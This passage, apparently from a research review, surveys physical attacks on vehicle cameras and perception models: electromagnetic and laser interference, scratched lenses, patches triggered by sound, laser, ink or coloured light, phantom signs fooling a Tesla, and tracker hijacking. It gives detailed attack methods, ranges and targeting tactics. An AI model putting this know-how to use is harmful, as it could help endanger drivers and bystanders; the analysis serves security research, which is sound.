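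The attacker can also exploit reflections inside the lens. In *GhostImage* (2020), a beam of patterned light entering the lens creates a ghost image that can make a classifier mislabel what is in the picture. The beam is so narrow that bystanders cannot see it, but if the camera is moving, the attacker must track it accurately to keep the beam on the lens. The experiments assumed that the object detector would include the ghost in the crop it passed to the classifier.

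### Electromagnetic interference

Wires and circuits inside a camera can act as unintended antennas. The type of sensor largely determines how much control this gives an attacker. In a CCD (charge-coupled device), the pixels send their charges one after another through a shared output. In a CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) sensor, the cheaper and more common type, each pixel has its own measuring circuit.

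Three papers report experiments that cover the range of results: *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Experiment | Cameras | What the attacker adds | Distance | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Ji and colleagues | 8 camera systems of 5 kinds | Coloured stripes | Up to 30 cm | Success rate of up to 98.5% for objects and 80.4% for people, counting any that the stripe hid, created or altered |
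| Ren and colleagues | 15 CCD cameras | A chosen picture | 7 cm for tests on models | Detectors found 97% to 100% of the cars injected into dark scenes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 CMOS sensor | Translucent coloured bands | About 5 cm | Four small detectors found 51% to 61% of objects, down from 71% to 77% |

Jiang, Ji and colleagues could corrupt much of a picture by causing a single row to be lost, without changing individual pixels. On the small computer they studied most closely, the camera sends its image row by row, and the receiver discards any row that arrives damaged. The next good row then takes its place. Rows with blue and green filters alternate with rows with green and red filters, so one lost row puts every later row out of step. The processor then reads green values as red or blue, and the picture turns purple from that point down. Losing a second row corrects the colours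 below it, leaving a purple stripe between the two lost rows. If many rows are missing, parts of successive frames appear joined together.

The attacker can control the position, width and number of these stripes. But the main experiments were untargeted, and the team's work on hiding, creating or altering specific objects was preliminary.

Ren and colleagues had much finer control because a CCD sends out its pixels in a known order. Interference during this process raises or lowers the value of the pixel being sent at that moment, so an attacker who varies the signal in time with the sensor can draw a picture. The attack is reconfigurable because they could also change the picture from frame to frame to make an animation.

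The researchers injected colour into all 15 cameras but list a usable greyscale signal for only ten. The attacker can choose the hue but not how pale the colour is, because each row contains pixels of only two colours and a signal that raises one lowers the other. The attack could brighten pixels by 114 to 156 levels out of 255 on analogue security cameras, but by only 41 to 103 on digital models.

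In one test, Ren and colleagues added fire to images that contained none and disrupted real fires with stripes. Accuracy fell from 77–83% to 15–21%, depending on the model and the set of images. Half the images showed a fire, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and the attack reversed most of the correct answers. In a cancer-detection test, accuracy fell from 66% to 40%, but the model was not far above chance even without the attack.

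These are the clearest cases in which interfering with a camera produced an output the attacker had chosen, but Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect on CMOS cameras. Zhang and colleagues later produced red, green and blue bands on a CMOS sensor without losing any rows. They could change the spacing of the bands but did not draw a chosen picture. They think the signal acts directly on the pixels but have not established how. The bands affected two detectors of other designs less than the four small ones, reducing the share of objects found by less than 1 percentage point for Faster R-CNN and by about 4 for DETR.

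For a car maker that uses CMOS cameras, the striped images are therefore more relevant evidence than the injected pictures. But the tests that produced the stripes placed the attacker's device no more than 30 centimetres from the camera. Ren and colleagues found that the change in brightness faded as they moved the antenna back to 60 centimetres. In their formula for longer distances, the required power grows with the square of the distance, so an attack from 7 metres would need 10,000 times as much power as one from 7 centimetres. The true figure may be even higher, because the formula is meant for antennas that are far apart, and the signal probably fades faster close to the camera.

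An attacker could hide a small remote-controlled device beside an unattended camera, as both Ren and colleagues and Jiang, Ji and colleagues suggest. The attacker would have to reach the camera but not open it. Someone that close could also cover the lens or break it, but they can turn interference on and off, so the camera's picture can stay normal until the target arrives.

To draw a picture at a chosen position, the attacker must keep the signal synchronised with the camera. Ren and colleagues propose doing this by detecting the weak electromagnetic signals that the camera gives off, but detecting them also becomes harder with distance. The attacker must first test a camera of the same model, because each model responds to different signals. *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (2026), a review of such work on many kinds of device,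 describes existing studies as often highly device-specific and insufficiently compared. Success on 15 cameras is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on an untested one.

### Altering the digital feed

An attacker with access to the digital feed between the camera and the model can replace the pixels directly. Jiang, Ji and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model, including its two main routes: wiring into the camera and taking over the image stream with malicious software. They cite Oyama and colleagues, who injected faults through a physical connection to the data lines. *Fool the Stoplight* lists network intrusion among the ways researchers have tried to disrupt traffic light recognition.

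This access removes most of the difficulties of radiating a signal. In the earlier formula for an attacked frame, x(t) + Tₜ(δ(t)), Tₜ stands for everything that distance, light and the camera do to the perturbation. An intruder in the feed adds δ(t) after these effects, so it reaches the model exactly as designed. If the intruder can also read the feed, they know when each frame begins and can adapt the attack to what the camera sees. Lin and colleagues, and Xiong and Chang, gave their simulated attackers this kind of access, so their results on timing apply more directly to an intruder than to someone with a laser at the roadside.

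An attacker can radiate interference at a camera without modifying it or its software, but altering the feed requires opening the hardware or compromising a computer. An attacker who has compromised a car's computer may also have simpler options, such as changing the model's outputs or the car's commands. Unsurprisingly, replaced pixels can fool a model, so the risk from altering the feed depends mainly on how well the maker protects the hardware and software.

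Physical interference and malicious software need different defences. A digital signature added by the camera can reveal that someone changed the image afterwards, but it will certify an image that sound or a laser corrupted before signing. Shielding can block radiated interference but not malicious software.

### A scratched lens as a passive contrast

The attacker in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* needs access to the camera only once, to make one or more small scratches on the lens or its cover. A scratch scatters light from a bright, compact source, such as a headlight, into a streak. The streak disturbs cues such as outlines and shading, which the targeted software uses to estimate distance from a single camera.

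The streak's position follows from simple geometry. If the light appears at point r in the image, and the scratch corresponds to a line through point q in direction s (a vector of length 1), the centre of the streak is

c = q + ((r − q) · s) s.

This is the point on the line closest to the light. In the picture, the streak moves with an oncoming car's headlights, so the attack follows its target without a tracking device.

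The scratch can be dormant or active, depending on the light in the scene. The attack is still fixed, because the attacker cannot change anything after making the scratch. In the example of the three vehicles, scratching the taxi's camera would leave the survey car and the bus unaffected. But the attacker could not choose when the taxi misjudged a distance, and any suitably placed light could activate the scratch.

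In the digital tests, a search chose the angle and position of two scratches for each short sequence of frames, and software added the streaks to images from 33 driving scenes. The distance models placed vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away, so a car 50 metres away could appear to be at 34 or 68 metres.

The researchers also mounted two cameras together behind identical covers, scratched one cover, and filmed a parked and an approaching car. The scratch changed the estimated distance by much more than the estimates normally fluctuate. They had no measured distances for this test and used the clean camera's estimate as the reference, so the result shows how far the scratch shifted the estimate but not its error relative to the true distance.

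## Experiments with patterns that stay harmless until triggered

A triggered pattern consists of an object in the scene, usually a printed patch, that models recognise correctly, and a trigger that changes how the object looks to the camera so that the model makes a mistake. The attacker can choose when the pattern takes effect, unlike someone who scratches a lens.

When an attack combines a patch with blur caused by sound, neither has to produce the whole effect alone. Ji and colleagues used only sound, so they had to find a blur that happened to resemble the object they wanted, and on average they succeeded in fewer than half of the frames. If a patch is already in view, it supplies the detail, and the blur only has to be close to the one the attacker planned for. The patch must also have no effect until it is triggered, so a full test measures success when triggered, correctness when dormant,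 and false activation.

### Training a patch to respond to blur

Zhu and colleagues, whose trigger is ultrasound, began by finding out which blurs they could produce. They disturbed a camera's stabilisation, compared the blurred picture with a sharp one, and described the blur by its strength in pixels and its direction. They then had a computer search for the patch that minimises

E[L_pos + λL_neg] + αL_TV + βL_content.

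E is the average over many road images, patch positions, and random changes of size, angle and colour. λ, α and β set how much each term counts.

L_pos is the penalty for failing under the intended blur. In a hiding attack it is −log(1 − s), where s is the detector's highest score for the object the attacker wants to hide. The penalty is 2.3 when s is 0.9 but only 0.1 when s is 0.1, so the search favours patches that lower the object's score under that blur.

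L_neg penalises the patch for having an effect without the trigger blur, whether the image is sharp or blurred differently. For a hiding attack, it is −log s plus a penalty for a misplaced detection box, so minimising it pushes the score back up. In a creating attack, the two loss terms swap roles. Training on several blurs of each kind helps the patch work when the trigger is slightly off and stay inactive under the mild blur of normal driving.

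For altering attacks on classifiers, L_neg is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the attacker's chosen label. This term penalises the chosen label while the patch is dormant but doesn't require the correct one, although the simulations count an attack as successful only if the classifier outputs the correct label while the patch is dormant.

L_TV is the same smoothness penalty that Lovisotto and colleagues used for their projections. L_content, used for camouflage, measures how much the patch differs from a harmless picture such as a cartoon character. It compares shapes and features extracted by a separate neural network, because pixel-by-pixel comparison tended to wash out the outline. Zhu and colleagues concede that an alert person may still notice the patch.

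In simulation, an attack counted as successful only if the patch worked under the intended blur and had no effect without it. Success averaged 88.4% for hiding and 91.9% for creating across three detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN), and 85.7% for altering across eight classifiers. Success varied widely between objects. Against the classifier Inception v3, the patch produced the label "traffic light" over 99% of the time and "trolleybus" 0.04% of the time.

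### Driving towards the patch

For the driving tests, Zhu and colleagues mounted a phone on a small self-driving vehicle and drove towards the patch at 5 km/h, from about 15 metres away to within 1 or 2 metres. Each drive gave about 300 frames. They scored it by its best stretch:

f(n) = maxⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[frame j + i fooled the detector], with i running from 1 to n.

The reported figure is the share of frames that fooled the detector, counted only over the n consecutive frames in which the attack did best. With n = 150, that covers about half of each drive.

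By this measure, when the attacker knew the detector, the attack succeeded in 100% of frames for hiding and 86.4% for creating. The second figure is an average of 100% for YOLOv3, 95.3% for YOLOv5 and 64.0% for Faster R-CNN. When the team tested the same videos on detectors the patches were not made for, the averages were 98.3% for hiding and 64.2% for creating.

Without the patch, the sound hid an ordinary stop sign in only 3.3% of frames, which shows that the resulting blur was not hiding the sign by itself.

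In all these drives, the sound source was attached to the vehicle, 5 centimetres from the phone. A separate set of drives compared the three positions in the team's threat model. The figures are again for the best 150 frames.

| Position of the sound source | Distance | Hiding | Creating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the target vehicle | 5 cm | 100% | 96.7% |
| In a following car | 1 m | 96.0% | 86.7% |
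| At the roadside | Up to 6 m | 93.3% | 91.3% |

The roadside result assumes that the attacker already knows the car's speed. The pitch that reaches a moving car depends on its speed, so a roadside attacker would have to measure the speed and correct for it continuously. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by driving at a constant speed.

### Replacing sound with a laser

To get a longer range, Liu and colleagues used the coloured stripe that a pulsing laser produces in a rolling-shutter camera. The stripe is harder to plan for than blur because its brightness depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and a stripe that is too bright or too faint doesn't trigger the patch.

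They therefore optimised the patch and the stripe together, in alternating steps. They first improved the patch for a range of stripes, then kept the patch fixed and searched for the stripe that suited it best. They then repeated both steps with a new range around that stripe. The final patch is suited to a stripe that the laser can produce, with some tolerance on either side.

The other difficulty is that laser light scatters inside the lens and leaves ripples across the stripe. Earlier work had simulated these as random noise with a normal distribution, which looked quite different from the real thing. Liu and colleagues measured the ripples by filming a black cloth with the laser off and then on. For each colour channel, the pattern is

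η = |average of frames with the laser − average of frames without it|.

Averaging removes the camera's own flicker, and the black background keeps the pixels from saturating. The team added the measured pattern to their simulated stripes during training.

In simulation, a patch trained for a fixed stripe using the method of Zhu and colleagues succeeded 15.2% of the time. Joint optimisation raised this to 41.8%, and adding the measured scatter raised it to 94.4%. These rates are averages over four kinds of attack, apparently on one detector and one classifier. The last gain would probably be smaller on a road, because the test stripes contained the same kind of scatter as the training stripes.

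Tests with a real laser, four stationary cameras and three detectors gave somewhat lower results. Liu and colleagues report 99.8% for hiding objects, 88.4% for creating them and 90.3% for changing one into another. But each figure averages the success rate with the laser on and the share of correct readings with it off. With the laser on, the success rates in their table average 99.6%, 79.0% and 84.4%.

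#### The comparison at 50 metres and 7 metres

Liu and colleagues say their attack succeeds 91.9% of the time at 50 metres, compared with 59% at 7 metres for the sound-triggered patch made by Zhu and colleagues. The 59% does not appear in Zhu and colleagues' paper, but is the average of two results from their range test, 70% for hiding and 48% for creating. Both were measured at 7 metres, the longest distance they tried, and they put the patch's limit at about 6 metres. At 5 metres, the same test gave 100% and 98%.

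The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car at the start of the drive, but the patch was never more than 15 metres from the car. In the stationary tests, creating a stop sign hardly ever worked when the patch was more than 12 metres away, because the patch then covered too few pixels. The laser lets the attacker stand further back, but the car still has to come close to the patch.

Both teams also drove at 5 km/h towards patches made for the same three detectors, so these results can be compared more closely. The table shows the results averaged over the three detectors.

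| Trigger | Hiding, best 50 frames | Hiding, best 150 frames | Creating, best 50 frames | Creating, best 150 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 5 cm from the camera | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.4% |
| Laser, up to 50 m from the camera | 100% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 44.4% |

The 91.9% is roughly the average of the laser's two figures for 50 frames. Over 150 frames, the laser created a stop sign about half as often as the sound did. The laser attack has a much longer range but was less reliable at creating objects, probably because someone had to keep the beam on a moving lens by hand.

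The hiding results are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not report testing the laser on a sign without a patch, whereas Zhu and colleagues ran the equivalent test for sound. Liu and colleagues observe that a green stripe destroys much of a stop sign's red colour, and Köhler and colleagues hid up to 75% of objects with laser stripes alone, according to the lower of two figures in their paper. The patch may therefore contribute little to hiding. A stripe alone is very unlikely to cause a false detection of a stop sign, so the results for creating signs are better evidence that the patch and trigger work together.

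As the car's speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the hiding attack's success rate fell from 100% to 84% of frames, and the creating attack's fell from 85.3% to 52.0%. At 50 km/h, the car covered the last 14 metres in about a second, and there were only 25 usable frames.

The detector missed the sign in all 75 frames at 20 km/h, but in a separate aiming test at that speed, the operator kept the laser on the lens in only 65.3% of frames. The operator may have aimed better in the detection test. If not, the detector must have missed the patched sign in some frames when the laser was off the lens, which would be false activation.

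### Ink that is dormant because it is transparent

Fluorescent ink avoids the conflict between the two states because it is nearly transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow. The designer doesn't have to find a shape that models ignore, so the method of Yuan and colleagues has no equivalent of L_neg. *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents the same attack under a new name, FIPatch.

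The pattern is a set of coloured circles, each defined by its position, radius, colour and opacity. Where a circle of colour γ and opacity a covers a pixel x, the simulated pixel becomes

(1 − a)x + aγ,

and the simulation then brightens the inked area to represent the glow. A search that needs only the model's outputs adjusts the circles to fool the model while keeping their total area small.

For the outdoor tests, Yuan and colleagues filmed signs with the cameras of a Tesla Model Y and ran the videos through standard models on a computer. They did not test Tesla's own software. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

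| Ambient light | Creating (YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN) | Hiding (YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN) | Altering (four classifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.3%, 98.7% | 91.6%, 87.8% | 98.9% to 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.2%, 88.3% | 69.2%, 64.9% | 92.2% to 94.3% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.6%, 83.4% | 31.5%, 25.9% | 74.6% to 84.1% |

The 98.31% success rate in the published abstract, the first figure in the table, is for creating a sign on a blank board in low light. Hiding a real sign was harder at every light level. The altering attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success.

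The ink works much better in daylight than the projector of Lovisotto and colleagues, which mostly failed at 600 lux. One likely reason is that the ink glows in its own colour, whatever the colour of the sign. Still, 3,000 lux is only a sixth of the light level on a sunny day.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the situation that motivates most of this research, an attack on one chosen vehicle among several. Several vehicles passed a sign on a closed road, and the team switched the lamp on only for the second one. The classifier misread the sign in most frames from the second vehicle and read it correctly for the others. The attack failed when the vehicle was still far away and on two later occasions. The team published no success rate for this demonstration, but it is the only one of these experiments in which the attacker spared one vehicle and attacked the next.

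### Coloured light and nearby objects

Jiang and colleagues tested two visible triggers, coloured light on the patch and an object placed beside it. With light, one patch had to produce a different effect under each of two colours and do nothing without a trigger. When training for the nearby object, they rebalanced the losses for the triggered and untriggered states at every step, giving more weight to whichever was lagging.

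The table shows results from simulations in which the attacker knew the model. An attack counted only if every state worked, including the dormant one.

| Task | Trigger | Wanted effect | Success rate, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel | Nearby object | Sign labelled as a building | 90.2%, 95.2% |
| Detecting objects | Nearby object | Sign hidden | 69.9%, 88.0% |
| Listing the objects in a picture | Nearby object | Sign left off the list | 88.7%, 93.8% |
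| Classifying signs | Two colours of light | Two different wrong labels | 62.3%, 95.9% |
| Detecting signs | Two colours of light | Sign hidden or mislabelled | 71.9%, 85.9% |
| Estimating distance | Two colours of light | Object too near or too far | 56.2%, 84.8% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models that label every pixel are the most vulnerable to a nearby object because they rely heavily on each pixel's surroundings. These models were also the most vulnerable to a harder version of the attack, in which the patch is never dormant and the object switches it from causing one wrong output to causing another. This version still succeeded 88% to 96% of the time against them, compared with 42% to 55% against detectors.

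Success falls steeply as the number of goals grows, but the attacker can choose which goals have the lower success rates. In a test with three colours, one set of weights gave success rates of 62%, 84% and 0.7% for the three effects, and another gave 46%, 66% and 71%. Success also depended on the choice of colours. The attack fooled the same classifier 95.9% of the time with blue and green light but 29.7% with orange and green.

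#### Outdoor tests

Real coloured light worked less well than simulated light. Jiang and colleagues shone a torch at a patched stop sign, switching between no colour and each of two colours while the camera stood still. The attack hid the sign in 96% to 99% of frames and made the detector detect a traffic light in 59% to 69%. All three states worked together in 37% to 49%.

Those tests seem to have taken place at twilight. At 2 p.m. the combined success rate for YOLOv5 was 0.1%, because sunlight overpowered the torch. At 8 p.m. it was 3.6%, because the detector recognised the sign without coloured light in only 7.0% of frames. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to poor visibility. A car with its headlights on would see the sign better, so this result is weak evidence of how the attack would work at night.

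The distance-estimation experiment used a patch on the back of a parked car and counted an error of at least 14% as a success. Depending on the model and the distance, the estimate was too short in 31% to 71% of frames under one colour and too long in 27% to 46% under the other.

The two YOLO detectors missed the sign in 90.4% and 95.5% of frames when the traffic cone was within 5 centimetres of it. At 15 to 20 centimetres they missed it in 44.1% and 51.5% of frames, and beyond 30 centimetres the cone had almost no effect. Stop signs usually stand about two metres above the ground, so a cone at the foot of the post would probably be too far away. The attacker would have to fix an object to the sign or its post, which is much more conspicuous than leaving a cone on the road. The short range also makes a road crew's cones less likely to activate the patch by accident.

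### Comparing success, dormancy and false activation

The figures below come from the physical tests. They use different measures and conditions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attack | Success when triggered | Correct when dormant | Tests of false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and sound: Zhu and colleagues | Hiding 100%, creating 86.4% | 97.8% to 99.8% | Vehicle speed, road surface, simulated blur, everyday sounds |
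| Patch and laser: Liu and colleagues | Hiding 98.0%, creating 44.4% | 99.1% | None |
| Fluorescent ink, at 200 lux: Yuan and colleagues | Hiding 87.8% to 91.6%, creating 98.3% to 98.7% | Not given separately | None |
| Patch and coloured light: Jiang and colleagues | Hiding 96% to 99%, altering 59% to 69% | 84% to 94% | None |
| Patch and cone: Jiang and colleagues | Hiding 90.4% to 95.5%, cone within 5 cm | 94% to 96% at 4 to 6 m | Only the cone at greater distances |

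The first two dormant figures measure different things. Zhu and colleagues scored false activations by the same rule as attacks, so their results describe the 150 frames in which the dormant patch behaved worst. Liu and colleagues applied the rule to correct readings, which means their results describe the frames in which it behaved best. Defenders and careful attackers need to know about the worst frames.

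#### Dormant for one model, active for another

A dormant patch must not disrupt sign recognition in any vehicle, including those with software the attacker has never seen. Jiang and colleagues tested this in simulation by showing each detector patches made for the others, with no coloured light. With a patch made for YOLOv3, YOLOv3 read the sign correctly in every image, but Faster R-CNN did so in only 52.9%. Faster R-CNN recognised the sign every time when the patch had been made for it, so the images themselves did not cause the errors.

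Other combinations did better, and the best reached 97.1%. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a switchable patch can go unnoticed by a survey car. If the survey car runs different software from the target, it may well misread the sign while the patch is supposed to be dormant. The attacker would need to train the dormant state against every model that passing cars are likely to run, and each model adds a condition the pattern must satisfy.

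Ink has an advantage here because it is dormant when transparent, and its transparency is much the same for every model. However, the ink that Yuan and colleagues applied became slightly visible over five days outdoors, reaching an opacity of up to 10%. They found that passing drivers and cameras still could not see it.

#### Vibration, daylight and other accidental triggers

Only Zhu and colleagues tested false activation in any depth. They measured the blur that forward movement causes at 40 to 60 km/h in low light and added it to 500 images, and the patch never took effect. With five times as much blur, which they equate to driving at 200 to 300 km/h, the patch took effect in 5.2% of images.

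A further test simulated vibration with 15 combinations of strength and direction that were not meant to activate the patch. Thirteen never did. The other two, which had half the intended strength and nearly the intended direction, activated it in 5% and 10% of images. The overall average of 1% obscures the importance of direction, since a jolt risks activating the patch by accident only if it shakes the camera in roughly the intended direction.

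In real drives at up to 15 km/h on three road surfaces, the dormant patch hid the sign in 0.2% of frames and created a false one in 2.2%. In a separate comparison of three speeds, the rates were 0.6% and 1.1%. Over 150 frames, 2.2% is about three frames, or a tenth of a second. Software that waits for several consistent readings would probably ignore such a brief error, but a survey car that stores its images might still record it. Playing car music, road noise and horns loudly next to the camera had no effect on the pictures or the motion sensors.

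These tests leave out the conditions in which false activation seems most likely. No drive exceeded 15 km/h, and hitting a pothole at 50 km/h shakes a camera much harder. Darkness should also increase the risk, because longer exposures increase blur.

For the other triggers, researchers mostly checked the dormant state by leaving the trigger off. Liu and colleagues did not expose their patch to other flickering lights, such as LED lamps, which can also leave stripes in rolling-shutter images. Daylight contains ultraviolet, so it could activate fluorescent ink by accident, but Yuan and colleagues do not report a separate test of this. They define a success as a correct reading with the lamp off and a wrong one with it on. If they applied that definition outdoors, their high success rates at 3,000 lux imply that daylight of that strength rarely activated the ink, although direct sunlight is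 much stronger.

Coloured light is the trigger that occurs most often by chance, in sunsets, brake lights and street lamps. With the torch's colours off, YOLOv5 recognised the patched sign in 97.4% of frames at 2 p.m. and 83.8% at 5 p.m. The evening light may have partly activated the patch, since one of the two trigger colours was orange, or the sign may have been harder to see. Jiang and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by filming a stop sign without the patch at the same hours.

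## Tests on moving vehicles and commercial driving systems

A car's software usually combines detections over time, plans a path and then operates the brakes and steering, so an attack can fool the model in many frames without changing how the car drives. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call a wrong model output a model-level failure, and call it a system-level failure when the vehicle breaks one of its safety or functional requirements. They cite earlier work in which some attacks fooled a model but had no effect on the vehicle, largely because the attacks' designers had ignored physical facts such as how hard a car can brake and where its camera sits. Nearly all the success rates in the experiments above count model-level failures.

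### From frames to drives

Suppose a car has 20 frames in which to notice a stop sign, and a single detection is enough to make it stop. An attack that hides the sign must work in all 20 frames. If it has a 90% chance of working in each frame, and the frames are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. An attack that creates a false sign has to work in only one frame, so under the same assumption, a 10% chance per frame gives it a success probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

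But successive frames are nearly identical, as in the drives above, so a model that misses the sign in one frame will usually miss it in the next. The table shows how much this matters.

| How the frames behave | Hiding attack that works in 90% of frames | Creating attack that works in 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four blocks of five identical frames | 66% | 34% |
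| All 20 identical | 90% | 10% |

When a system waits for several detections before it reacts, an attacker can hide a real sign from it more easily but has more trouble getting it to react to a false one.

An attack's failures can also depend more on distance than on chance. The infrared display, for example, stopped fooling several models at close range. Zhu and colleagues scored only the best 150 frames, which suits a creating attack but can leave out the moment when a hidden sign becomes visible.

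### Phantoms that last half a second

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a commercial car brake for objects that were not there. They tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera-based system that alerts the driver. They define a phantom as a flat image of an object, projected or shown on a screen, that a driver-assistance system treats as real. The image contains no adversarial pattern. The detector correctly recognises a pictured stop sign, but the system wrongly acts as if the sign were real. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which includes a projected phantom among its attacks, also distinguishes phantoms, which exploit what the model is meant to do, from adversarial patterns, which exploit its weaknesses. The attacker therefore does not need to know the model or run any optimisation to create a phantom.

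In one test, the team projected an image of a person onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph.

To find out how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected, researchers projected a stop sign onto a screen 2 metres in front of the car for between 1 and 24 consecutive frames, at 24 frames a second. They varied the starting frame so that the result would not depend on when the sign appeared. The Tesla detected every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds, but the design allowed at most 14 presentations at each of those durations, so the true rate could be somewhat below 100%. The Mobileye device needed only an eighth of a second, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University.

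The researchers then hid a stop sign in an advertisement (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021, *Demo*). They put the sign in the corner of nine consecutive frames, lasting 500 milliseconds in total, and played the video on a 42-inch television beside a car on a campus road, to simulate a hacked billboard. The Tesla approached with Autopilot engaged and stopped in the middle of the road. They describe one successful run and give no success rate. The project page's headline says the sign was visible for 125 milliseconds, but this is probably the Mobileye figure, since the demonstration paper gives 500.

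The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid object where the phantom appeared. Nassi and colleagues think the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and acted on the camera's detection. Charlie Miller, then head of autonomous vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, objected in the WIRED article that most fully autonomous cars would not have been fooled because they also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Nassi replied that a car that ignores objects only its camera detects will probably have some accidents. The team had not tested a car with lidar, and the experiment did not measure how well a carmaker can combine sensors, which is the point in dispute.

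Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was for attentive drivers who were ready to take over. An attentive driver could override an unnecessary stop, but perhaps not before the car behind had to brake.

In these tests, a reconfigurable attack changed the motion of a commercial car, which none of the projector, laser or ultrasound experiments on patches and signs described earlier attempted. The tests covered two generations of Tesla's driving computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3, which were in use in 2020, so they don't show how later hardware or software would react.

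### Printed patches on four commercial cars

Hiding a real sign from a commercial car has proved much harder. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks, all of them fixed, on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. One was a version of the stop-sign stickers made by Eykholt and colleagues. The team had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches against two publicly available detectors and relied on them also working on the cars. They drove past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver would need it.

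Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The team ran each combination three times. Two combinations worked every time, both hiding the stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

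Attacks had been more successful in earlier tests on single cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. One of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues tested had also fooled an unnamed commercial car in the paper that introduced it, but it fooled none of the four cars in their tests. These results are compatible, because a patch that works every time on one car may never work on another. An attacker targeting a particular taxi would need to test the attack on that model of car.

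### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that many attacks failed because the cars kept detected signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run, even after a minute. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it, but these cars seemed to keep the sign until they had passed its position.

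Memory cannot explain all of the failures. The fourth car kept the sign in memory for less than 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed. Two attacks did succeed, both on one of the three cars with a long memory. Patches designed for one model often fail on another, which probably accounts for many of the 28 failures.

Memory still changes what an attacker has to achieve. Let d be the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to commit a sign to memory. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) periods in which the car could memorise the sign. If the attack works in the same share x of frames throughout, Wang and colleagues' estimates of its success against the whole system become

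x^m for hiding, and

1 − (1 − x)^m for creating.

With five periods and x = 50%, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and creating about 97%. The full formulas let x vary with distance, but they treat the periods as independent and use the share of frames fooled as the chance of fooling the car for a whole period. They therefore have the same weakness as the 20-frame illustration.

Wang and colleagues also prove that when both kinds of attack work in the same share of frames at every distance, a creating attack is at least as likely to succeed as a hiding attack. One step of the proof is exact only if each measured stretch of road matches one memory period, but the conclusion holds whenever the sign is in view for at least one full period.

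The formulas give much lower success rates than the published ones when applied to real measurements. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the three attacks hid a stop sign in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames, but their estimated success rates against a car with memory were 7%, 45% and 5%. The last attack had worked in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, so the car would have had plenty of time to notice the sign. One of the original papers also included a creating attack, which had an estimated success rate of 64% against models the attacker had not seen, compared with 12% for the same paper's hiding attack.

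When a car remembers the signs it has detected, an attacker who controls the timing needs to start early. The team began each run about 50 metres from the sign, just beyond the distance at which the cars could detect it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. A hiding attack has to work from the moment the sign becomes readable until the car has passed it. The roadside ultrasound that Zhu and colleagues tested reached about 6 metres, so a car with this kind of memory would probably have stored the sign long before the attack began. An emitter attached to the car would avoid this problem.

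Starting early also makes the attack less selective. If the trigger acts on the scene and has to be on for the last 50 metres of the taxi's approach, any other car within that distance will also be exposed to the active pattern. A creating attack can be much shorter, as the half-second phantom was, so it will affect fewer bystanders.

The effects of altering attacks are harder to predict. If a car reads a speed limit correctly at 40 metres and incorrectly at 10, the result depends on whether the later reading replaces the earlier one. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They measured what the dashboard displayed, so their results do not show how a car that brakes automatically for signs would behave.

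### Hijacking the tracker

Driving software also uses a tracker, which links detections of the same moving object across frames and estimates its speed and path. The tracker usually starts a track only after several consecutive detections and drops it only after the object has been missing for several frames. According to Ma, Wang and colleagues in *ControlLoc*, an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have a significant effect, so it could fail in only one.

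Their own attack needs just a few frames because it exploits the delay before a tracker drops an object:

1. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector draw its box slightly to one side. The false box overlaps the old one enough for the tracker to link them, so the tracker calculates that the car is moving sideways.
2. A second patch hides the car for a few frames. With no detection to correct it, the tracker keeps moving the car's estimated position in the false direction.
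3. When the detector finds the car again, the track is too far away to match. The tracker needs several more detections before it starts a new one.

The attacker can choose the direction in which a car appears to move. A car ahead can seem to leave the lane, which could cause a collision, or a parked car can seem to move into the lane, which could cause an emergency stop.

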